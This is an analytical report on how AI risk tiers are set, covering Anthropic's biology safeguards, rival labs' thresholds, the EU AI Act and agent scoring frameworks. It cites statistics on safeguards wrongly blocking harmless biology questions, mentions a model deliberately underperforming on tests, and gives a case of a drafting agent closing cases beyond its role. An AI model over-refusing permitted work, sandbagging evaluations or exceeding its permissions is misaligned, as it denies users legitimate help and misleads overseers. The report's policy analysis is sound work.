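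Another exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise.

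Since CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, that finding counts against ruling it out. The evidence is limited because only five teams took part, they worked on a defensive problem, and all the biologists had doctorates. A written plan is also far from a working weapon. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's failings, including weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Those failings are reasons to think that the model can't replace a top specialist, but the company published no rule for how many would have to disappear before it changed its conclusion.

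Mowshowitz (2026) raised the same problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, when Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026. He quoted results from two research exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have put it above. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in ability before it happened.

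His objection is hard to answer within the present system. If each model is only modestly better than the last, the comparison between them never looks alarming. Chains of medical devices, each cleared by the FDA by comparison with an earlier one, have the same weakness. A fixed standard, such as a feasibility score of 6 out of 10, would at least show how far models were from reaching it. It would also have to be hard to revise, or the company could move it as its models got closer.

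### No model has moved down

Anthropic appears to have published no decision to move Opus 4, or any later model, from the stronger safeguards to the baseline. Its leading models since Opus 4 have all kept the CB-1 treatment, including Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), according to its system card, and Opus 5.5.

The reasoning has changed. For Opus 4, the company described an open question it was still investigating. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model passed CB-1, but that the model was generally more capable than earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" as passing. The provisional classification of one model has become the main reason for classifying the next one the same way. This is sensible because a more capable model shouldn't have weaker safeguards than its predecessor, but if the original caution was unnecessary, every later classification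 repeats the error.

The company also has little reason to look for such an error. According to its system card, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold when safeguards are already in place. This is reasonable if the answer wouldn't change anything, but it means the doubt that justified the tier no longer leads to the research that could settle it.

Moving Opus 4 to a lower risk tier would have become less useful each month, because customers moved on to newer models. Medical devices stay on sale for decades, so even a slow reclassification can help their makers. A new leading AI model comes out every few months, so a six-month investigation may end when hardly anyone still uses the model. To be of much use, a process for lowering AI risk tiers would probably have to apply to a type of model or safeguard.

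Anthropic also promised to "adjust" the protections, and in August 2026 it loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, while continuing to treat the model as dangerous. It also varies the safeguards by user, even when the model's hazard is the same. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those two products are the same underlying model, and organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for the less restricted one.

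### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and whether the tiers match

In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, by treating it as having High capability in biology. It did the same for GPT-5, stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High. In April 2026, it also treated GPT-5.5 as High. The table compares the definitions in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which Anterola and colleagues still used in July 2026, with those of the other two companies.

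| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | CB-1 | High | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Novice" actors | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What counts | Significant help with weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
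| Next tier up | CB-2 | Critical | None published |

Anterola and colleagues find that the definitions converge on the same general idea, but call this convergence "only textual" because the companies use different tests and Anthropic itself considers its wording too vague to judge with confidence. The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares a model with what people could do in 2021, so improvements in ordinary search tools since then could count towards the threshold. Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, which in turn depends on how many people would try to misuse the model. The same model could therefore be rated High by OpenAI and fall below the threshold at Google DeepMind without either company making a mistake.

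Google DeepMind also has an alert threshold, set below the critical level. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for these weapons but not the critical level, and that the company added precautionary safeguards anyway. It did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When a company gives a model an alert status, outsiders can see that the question of whether it is dangerous is still open. When Anthropic treats a model as CB-1 or OpenAI treats one as High, outsiders can't tell from the label alone whether the company found a danger or merely failed to rule one out. How much protection an alert status provides depends on what the company has to do when a model reaches it. If it triggers no fixed safeguards, a company could use it to avoid the higher tier.

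The clearest mismatch between capability and risk tier is in computer hacking. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but no tier in Anthropic's policy applied, because the company had dropped hacking from the policy in February without ever setting a threshold for it. As a common minimum, Anterola and colleagues propose that every company strengthen safeguards for any model that completes the attack even once. They could not propose a minimum for biology, because nobody has measured how much AI helps with the hardest practical steps.

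### What a trial with novices could and couldn't show

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the 2025 precautions were necessary. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while attempting a series of real laboratory tasks similar to those involved in building a virus. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

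In the group with AI, 5.2% of people completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

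The main result rests on about four successes in one group and five in the other, so it does not prove that the models were harmless. A rough calculation from those counts gives a ratio of 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI nearly tripling it. If the threshold were a doubling, both the trial and the pooled estimate would fall in the "unresolved" row of the earlier table.

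The trial was too small to answer the question because so few people in either group finished. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had. Marshall and colleagues also say it had too little statistical power. Easier tasks would have produced more successes and a narrower interval, but they would have been less realistic.

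The result still makes a tenfold effect on novices very unlikely, and about 19 in 20 novices failed even with AI. Anyone who expected 2025 models to turn novices into competent virologists should have become less worried. The trial provides little information about people with some training, who might ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two earlier experiments, by OpenAI and the research institute RAND, in which older models gave participants no significant benefit in planning attacks. It also describes a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. According to one critique, laboratory studies understate the danger because experts overrate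 the importance of hands-on skill.

The computer study and the laboratory trial may both be right. An attack requires several steps to succeed in a row, so Anterola and colleagues model its probability as a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose that planning succeeds half of the time and each of two practical steps succeeds 5% of the time. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.125%. If AI makes planning certain to succeed, the chance rises to 0.25%. It has doubled, but it is still only one in 400, and further help with planning can't raise it any more.

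Whether such a model crosses a threshold depends on if the threshold is defined by the relative increase (a doubling) or the absolute increase (an eighth of a percentage point). Phrases such as "significantly help" don't specify which. The total also stays low only while the practical steps remain difficult. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory robots and AI design tools are already making these steps easier, and that someone with several ways to complete a step is more likely to get past it.

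No laboratory trial of novices using the much stronger models of 2026 appears to have been published. Anthropic ran exercises with a current model, Mythos 5.2, and in each of the two research scenarios at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the time allowed without it. But the exercises did not test these opinions against a similar group working without the model.

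### What the safeguards cost

For Opus 4, Anthropic expected the classifiers to require only moderate extra computing and to block legitimate questions in "a narrow range of traffic", but it did not say how often in its report on the decision. The drawbacks are better documented for Fable 5, which has the expanded biology safeguards.

When one of the Fable 5 classifiers blocks a question, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, almost all biology questions triggered this "fallback" at launch. Users complained that harmless requests set it off and that it sometimes interrupted their work. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifiers' instructions to let through more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology, and the number of fallbacks fell by about 85%.

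If the new instructions let nothing dangerous through and people kept asking the same questions, then at least 85% of the original fallbacks were false alarms, and many of the rest may have been too. The figure does not measure how many scientists lost useful help, because a fallback to a slightly weaker model may make no difference to a student but a great deal to a virologist. Three months later, the biology blogger Stephen Turner still warned in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* (2026) that real biology work with that newer model would probably hit a guardrail. This is one user's impression, but nobody seems to have published a better measurement of what researchers lose.

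The August change also shows how a company can reduce the drawbacks of over-classification by sorting questions more finely, without moving a model to a lower tier. Marshall and colleagues created a set of 542 test questions for this purpose, written by 15 experts. Models should refuse the most dangerous questions for all ordinary users, answer a middle group only for verified researchers, and answer the 144 harmless ones for everybody. Some of the harmless questions mention alarming subjects to catch models that react to words instead of danger.

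There are limits to how well safeguards can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues cite a study of 32 models that found a strong correlation between blocking harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The problem is worst in biology, where developing a vaccine can require growing the same organism an attacker would want.

### Was the precaution right?

The earlier expected-loss formula assumed that the higher tier prevents all of the harm. Safeguards on an AI model only prevent some of it, and their costs arise whether or not the model is dangerous. Let e be the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent, p the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if someone misuses it, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

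p × e × L > C.

In May 2025, the chance that the model was dangerous was uncertain but not negligible, since outside experts had noticed a change in its abilities. The harm could have been a very large number of deaths, while the burden of classifiers that covered a narrow subject was modest. If the harm is 10,000 times the burden and the safeguards prevent half of the harm, they are worth having once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 5,000. Neither the evidence available then nor the later trial with novices comes close to ruling out a chance that small.

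Another argument for the decision is that it gave Anthropic practice with the safeguards. Constantin reports that by August 2026 the company's own tests had found that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to somebody trying to build a biological weapon. By then Anthropic had been running classifiers on public models for more than a year. This benefit doesn't depend on whether Opus 4 itself was dangerous, but it would justify a trial run of the safeguards just as much as a permanent tier.

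The weakest part of the case for the precaution is e. The classifiers can't stop an attacker who switches to an equally capable model without them. If switching is easy, e might be 1% instead of 50%, and in the same example the safeguards would be worth using only if the chance of danger exceeded 1%. For the most capable models, an attacker may have few alternatives at first, but more appear as other developers catch up. The safeguards can therefore be well worth using at a model's release and much less useful a year later, even if the model was dangerous all along.

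## The EU AI Act: high-risk systems and models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts risk tiers into law, whereas Anthropic can reword its own capability thresholds, as it did in May 2026. The Act has one set of tiers for AI systems, the products people use, based on their purpose, and another for general-purpose models, which developers build into many different systems, based on their capabilities. The rules put doubtful models in the higher tier, because a model trained with enough computing power stays there unless its developer shows that it doesn't belong. For systems, the rules let the company that would have to pay for the higher tier decide most doubtful cases.

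### Two routes into the high-risk tier

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two ways for a system to be high-risk. Article 6(1) covers products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. In education, for example, the list includes software that decides who gets a university place but not software that draws up the timetable.

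Both routes to high-risk classification bring duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and security. Regulated products still follow the assessment procedure that their sector's law requires, while most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance. Of the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply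 by August 2030. This exemption gives companies a reason not to change existing designs, as with old medical software.

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that shortens the wait for a lift is therefore outside the tier unless a fault in it could open the doors between floors. This exception depends on what a failure would do, regardless of how likely it is, which is also the main weakness of Rule 11 for medical software. Yet Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

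### One listed use, and four ways out

Article 6(2) works like the highest-indicator rule. If one of a system's intended purposes is on the list, the system is high-risk, however harmless its other purposes are. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that human involvement has no effect at this step, because it doesn't change what the system is for. COCIR's proposal for medical software would instead lower the class when a professional oversees the product.

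Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that don't materially influence a decision. To be exempt, a system has to meet one of four conditions. The table gives hypothetical examples from recruitment, which is a listed use.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Converting CVs into a single file format |
| Improving finished human work | Tidying the wording of a recruiter's completed assessment |
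| Detecting departures from past decisions, with proper human review | Flagging an unusual rejection so that a manager can look at it again |
| A preparatory task | Translating applications before a recruiter reads them |

The exemption is a highest-indicator rule in reverse, because meeting any one of its four conditions is enough to move a system to a lower tier. However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even if it meets all four conditions and a person makes the final decision. Profiling roughly means using personal data to evaluate people's characteristics automatically.

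Companies can try to manipulate any tiering system. For example, a company might split a recruitment tool into small modules and claim an exemption for each. Under the European Commission's draft, linked modules count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and the same rule applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Modules that are "genuinely separable" and don't feed the decision can still be exempt.

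### Who decides when the answer is unclear

Under Article 6, the provider decides whether its system's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses and whether an exemption applies. If the provider is unsure, the European Commission's draft guidance suggests asking the AI Act service desk or the national authority, but the system doesn't move to a higher tier while the provider waits for an answer. Article 6 has no equivalent to the European rule for biological agents, which places an organism in the higher group when its classification is unclear.

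A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed two entries from the form, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The H2N2 samples showed the danger of recording a tier without the reason for it. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public can see only which condition the provider relies on.

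The European Commission's *Article 80* describes how an authority can correct a wrong exemption. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. If the evaluation confirms this, the authority must order the provider to comply and may set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine. A provider also faces a fine, even if it meets the deadline, if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk duties.

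A simple calculation shows how weak the incentive to choose the higher tier can be. Let p be the probability that the system is truly high-risk, q the probability that an authority discovers a mistake, C the cost of complying and F the fine. Choosing the higher tier costs the provider C. Claiming the exemption costs pq(C + F) on average, so the exemption is cheaper unless

F > C × (1/(pq) − 1).

With p at 50% and q at 10%, the fine F would have to be more than 19 times the cost of complying. If the provider makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time, F is zero. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and customers who insist on compliance, which are all reasons for caution. It also assumes that complying late costs no more than complying early, which is probably wrong for a system that needs new training data.

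If a provider with a borderline system reads the high-risk list narrowly and decides the system isn't on it, authorities may find this harder to detect than a claimed exemption. Article 6(4) requires documentation and registration only from providers whose systems are on the list but exempt, and Article 80 deals with the same group. Authorities have general powers to investigate other providers, but no database entry to help them find these systems.

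### When a device class sets the AI tier

Suppose a program uses machine learning to predict a patient's migraines, and a doctor uses the prediction to choose a treatment. Because the program provides information for a treatment decision, Rule 11 puts it in at least class IIa. A notified body must therefore assess it, so the program meets both conditions in Article 6(1) and is also high-risk AI. If it were in class I, its maker could certify it without a notified body, and Article 6(1) would not apply.

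If class IIa is too high for this program, the AI tier is too high for the same reason. Under the Act, the tier depends only on whether the product contains AI and needs an outside examiner. A separate assessment of the danger might catch a mistake in the device class, but the tier is set without one.

The Omnibus keeps the link between a medical device's class and its AI tier. It moved machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly and into the group whose own sectoral law is supposed to include equivalent requirements, but medical devices stayed in the first group. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreements about this list of products had delayed the deal in April. The narrower definition of a safety component doesn't usually lower the tier of medical software, because the software is usually a regulated product in itself. Its maker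 also can't use the exemption in Article 6(3), which applies only to Annex III. The only way to a lower AI tier is a lower device class, so the reform of Rule 11 matters for both laws.

Under the Omnibus, over-classified software will be just as common as before, but each case should cost less. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be dropped. One assessment can cover both laws, and the maker can run a single quality system. The savings depend on notified bodies having time for the AI part of the work. Those already approved for medical devices may do it for now, but they must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028, six months before the duties begin.

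The Commission's December 2025 proposal would go further by treating medical devices like machinery, so the AI requirements would apply to medical software through medical device law. Legislators have not yet agreed on the text.

### An office agent that starts to screen applicants

In the second example, no device class determines whether the system is high-risk. A company sells an AI agent that answers email, edits documents and manages calendars. A customer's personnel manager gives the agent 200 job applications and asks for the ten best candidates.

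Choosing the ten best applicants is clearly a listed high-risk use. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, includes automated tools for matching and ranking candidates. The agent also profiles applicants, because it evaluates each one from personal data, so it can't be exempt. Even without the profiling rule, the Commission considers that a job-matching system can't be exempt if its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

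The seller's description of the agent determines who has the provider's duties. If the seller advertised it for general office work and didn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. The agent would then be high-risk from the day it went on sale, even for customers who only want their meetings summarised. A clause in the terms of service that forbids using the agent for recruitment isn't enough to exclude that use if the advertisements show it sorting CVs.

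This is the closest the draft comes to a rule for cases of doubt, because vagueness about the purpose counts against the seller. It also removes the advantage that makers of medical software can gain from a vague label. The drawback is that it can over-classify. If 2% of customers use the agent for hiring, the other 98% are using a high-risk system for ordinary work. The seller can avoid this by clearly excluding such uses in all its materials, which has little downside unless it wants those customers.

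If the seller excluded recruitment throughout, the agent isn't high-risk when it goes on sale. Under Article 25(1), a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by sharing documentation and known limitations and giving technical access, but the amended Article 25(2) releases a seller from this duty if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The personnel manager's employer would then have to document and test an agent that it didn't build, with no right to the seller's help. Its realistic options are to stop using the agent for recruitment or to buy a product designed for it.

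That result is defensible, because the customer created the exposure and the seller had warned against it. But the manager only typed a request and may not know that the law could now treat the employer as a provider. It is not settled whether a request like this changes a system's "intended purpose", and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. If the agent's seller also developed the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the seller while a national authority supervises the customer, and neither is likely to see what one manager asked an agent to do.

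### Agents have no tier of their own

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't legally define an agent. The Act treats an agent as an AI system, and if the agent runs on another company's general-purpose model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately. The Omnibus has since added "Agentic AI" to a list of technologies that notified bodies use to describe their expertise, but it doesn't define the term or assign it a risk tier.

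An agent's tier depends on its purpose. Nannini and colleagues compare common types of agent, most of which share much the same technical design. Agents that screen job applicants are high-risk, while those that write and deploy code mainly face transparency duties under the Act, although other EU laws may apply. How freely an agent can act is not an indicator for the high-risk tier. A program that only ranks applicants for a person to review is high-risk, but an agent with permission to delete all of a company's files is not, unless its purpose is listed. The list protects people whose rights depend on decisions about them better than it protects people harmed by an agent's mistakes in other work.

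Wrongly placing an agent in the high-risk tier can have unusually serious consequences. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. More paperwork would not make such an agent compliant. The law is meant to keep it off the market if it endangers people's rights, but if it was classified as high-risk by mistake, it is effectively banned without good reason.

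### When the wording is unclear

If the Act's wording leaves the status of many systems unclear, the rule for classifying them matters more than the list of high-risk uses. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 AI systems are clearly high-risk, 40 clearly are not, and 40 could be read either way. With the same list, a rule that treats unclear systems as high-risk would put 60 systems in the high-risk tier, while letting the provider decide could keep the number at 20.

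Nobody seems to have counted how many real systems have an unclear classification under the amended law. Legislators did acknowledge in the preamble to the Omnibus that the original definition of a safety component lacked the necessary clarity.

Testing cannot resolve doubt about the Act's wording. When a laboratory is unsure how dangerous an organism is, it can study the organism, so a provisional higher tier makes sense. But studying a recruitment program won't show what "materially influencing" a decision means. A rule that placed doubtful cases in the higher tier would keep such systems there until a regulator or court interpreted the law, and their developers could do little to speed that up.

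The Commission's guidelines are supposed to clarify how to interpret the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*; Commission announcement). The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The guidelines won't be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

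The draft, at nearly 150 pages, still leaves some cases unclear. It counts sole traders as natural persons even in their business activities, and scoring a natural person's creditworthiness is a listed use. But it also says that a system scoring the owner of a business that is not a legal entity doesn't evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. The two statements may be compatible if the type of data is what matters. However, a sole trader's business debts are also personal debts, so a lender could reasonably apply either passage to its own product.

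### The presumption for large models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including notification, risk assessment and mitigation, and incident reporting, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties have applied since August 2025, so the Omnibus's delay for high-risk systems doesn't affect them.

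Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the line. With 20% more text, it needs about 1.08 × 10^25 and crosses it.

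Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it, which can be before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments aren't sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the tier. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider must base its case on the model's capabilities.

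The Act's rule for models with systemic risk combines both cautious rules. Training compute alone is enough to put a model in the higher tier, and the model stays there if its risk is in doubt. The rule resembles the American one for new medical devices, except that a small model starts in the lower tier. Ruling out a danger can be difficult, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first criteria as the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The remaining criteria, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is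 available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That presumption alone doesn't decide the tier, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. Autonomy and access to tools, which aren't criteria for the high-risk tier, can therefore contribute to a systemic-risk designation for the model underneath an agent.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The Act gives no express right to reconsideration to a provider whose model was not designated but crossed the compute threshold, and whose first arguments failed, even if better tests appear a year later. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier, but the list doesn't show how many providers persuaded it to exclude their models.

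The table compares the Act's four ways of assigning a tier.

| Route | Does one indicator decide? | What happens in doubt | Way down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated products, Article 6(1) | No, both conditions must hold | Provider decides, subject to the product's own law | Lower product class or a change of purpose |
| Listed uses, Article 6(2) | Yes, one listed use | Provider decides, and an authority can correct it | Exemption that the provider assesses itself |
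| Models above 10^25 operations | Yes, compute | Higher tier | Evidence with the notification |
| Designated models | No, the Commission weighs several criteria | Commission decides | Request after six months, with new reasons |

### Compute as an indicator in 2026

The best argument for using training compute as a risk indicator is that a developer knows it early and can measure it easily. Tests of dangerous abilities need a finished or nearly finished model, and by 2026 several of the biology tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished frontier models from one another. Compute has no such upper limit, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming, as it might with a test score.

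The cost of a false alarm, C, is usually small relative to the cost of the project. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A company that can afford this can normally afford a risk assessment. A university or a small company is unlikely to reach 10^25 operations by accident.

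Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would then take only about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, a ninth of the threshold. The newer model would be as dangerous as the older one, but the Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk.

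The same progress also causes the threshold to include too many models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the leading models improve, a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations falls further behind them, yet the presumption still puts it in the tier. A fixed threshold thus becomes too high for identifying models with a particular dangerous ability and too low for covering only the leading models. Raising it would exclude more of the models that have fallen behind, but it would also miss more models with the dangerous ability.

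Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the figure in the July 2026 text is still 10^25. The Commission can designate an efficient model that falls below the threshold, if it has noticed the model and has the staff to assess it. The provider of an unremarkable model above the threshold can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. If both procedures work, the presumption works reasonably well as a first screen, because it only has to determine which party must produce the evidence.

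Training compute also doesn't change when somebody gives a finished model more time to reason, better tools or access to a company's systems. Two agents built on the same model have the same training compute, even if one drafts letters and the other controls a bank account. Annex XIII takes some account of tools and autonomy, but only for the model as a whole, so it can't distinguish between those two deployments.

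## Scoring schemes for AI agents

An AI agent's risk can change even if its underlying model does not, for example when someone connects a letter-drafting agent to the accounting system so that it can pay invoices, or stops checking its drafts. The EU AI Act has no tier specifically for agents, but several groups proposed scoring schemes for them in 2026. One of the most detailed, TrustX ARC, sets an agent's tier by its highest indicator alone, which could fill the top tier with harmless agents even if assessors seldom made mistakes. Another scheme uses a weighted score, which can keep an agent that makes irreversible payments out of the top tier. Nobody appears to have tested either scheme against the harm that real agents cause.

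### What can change after approval

An agent's risk depends on the tools it can call, what its accounts allow it to do with them, the data it can read, and how closely people supervise it. All four can change after approval. Even an accurate list of an agent's tools may barely narrow the range of things it can do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, points out that an agent with access to a computer and a browser can do whatever a person could do with them.

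*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes the problem for banks, which keep registers of the statistical models they use. These registers record a model's inputs, outputs and validation as fixed. But an agent chooses its tools while it works, and may choose differently when it gets the same task twice. It may also hand work to agents that its owner didn't configure, and the supplier can update the underlying model on a schedule the bank doesn't control.

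The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives an illustrative case of a service agent meant only to draft replies to the public. Some reply actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as closed. During a busy period, the agent triggers these closures, and some people get incomplete service. An assessor who relied on the words "draft only" would have scored the agent's risk too low, because its permission to use reply actions also let it close cases.

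### ARC's twelve dimensions

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The table gives the two ends of each scale.

| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person must approve every action | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | The task at hand | The whole organisation |
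| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises only | Executes full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | The whole organisation or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible actions | Irreversible or cascading actions |
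| Control authority | Works alone | Orchestrates fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or highly valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes |

An agent is in the top tier if it scores 3 on any of the twelve dimensions or works with full autonomy, which the assessor records separately on a five-level scale. Otherwise, an agent whose highest score is 2 is in the middle tier. An agent can be in the lowest tier only if it scores 1 on every dimension. Controls for the top tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the company's board may also have to approve the agent.

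Liu and colleagues also average the twelve scores and state that the average, with a cutoff of 1.5, helps to separate the lower two tiers. The average never changes the result, because a single 2 already puts an agent in the middle tier and, without a 3, an average of 1.5 requires at least six 2s. An agent with one 2 and eleven 1s averages 1.08 and an agent with twelve 2s averages 2, but both are in the middle tier. The dimension scores therefore combine by a pure highest-indicator rule.

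Liu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. They concede that it may discourage useful tools, but expect early warnings to lead to better products in the long run. They score seven types of agent to illustrate how the rule sorts them.

| Type of agent | Dimensions scoring 3 | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 4 | 2.33 | High |
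| Tool-using agent | 2 | 2.08 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a driverless car | 4 | 1.92 | High |
| Decision support | 1 | 1.42 | High |
| Transaction agent | 0 | 1.25 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 0 | 1.17 | Medium |
| Code autocomplete | 0 | 1.17 | Medium |

None of the seven examples is in the lowest tier. A chatbot that answers questions from internal documents doesn't qualify because it remembers the conversation and reads those documents. Code autocomplete doesn't qualify for similar reasons, although according to ARC's own guide to coding tools, software that only suggests code should be in the lowest tier. If hardly any useful agent can score 1 on everything, as the lowest tier requires, ARC has two tiers in practice instead of three.

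The transaction agent's tier looks too low. The agent makes purchases and payments, and ARC's rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", but the worked example gives it a 1 for action authority. It also gets a 1 for reversibility, which would be right only if every payment were easy to reverse. Raising either score to 3 would move the agent to the top tier. The highest-indicator rule guards against a low average hiding a danger, but it doesn't work if the assessor scores the dangerous dimension too low.

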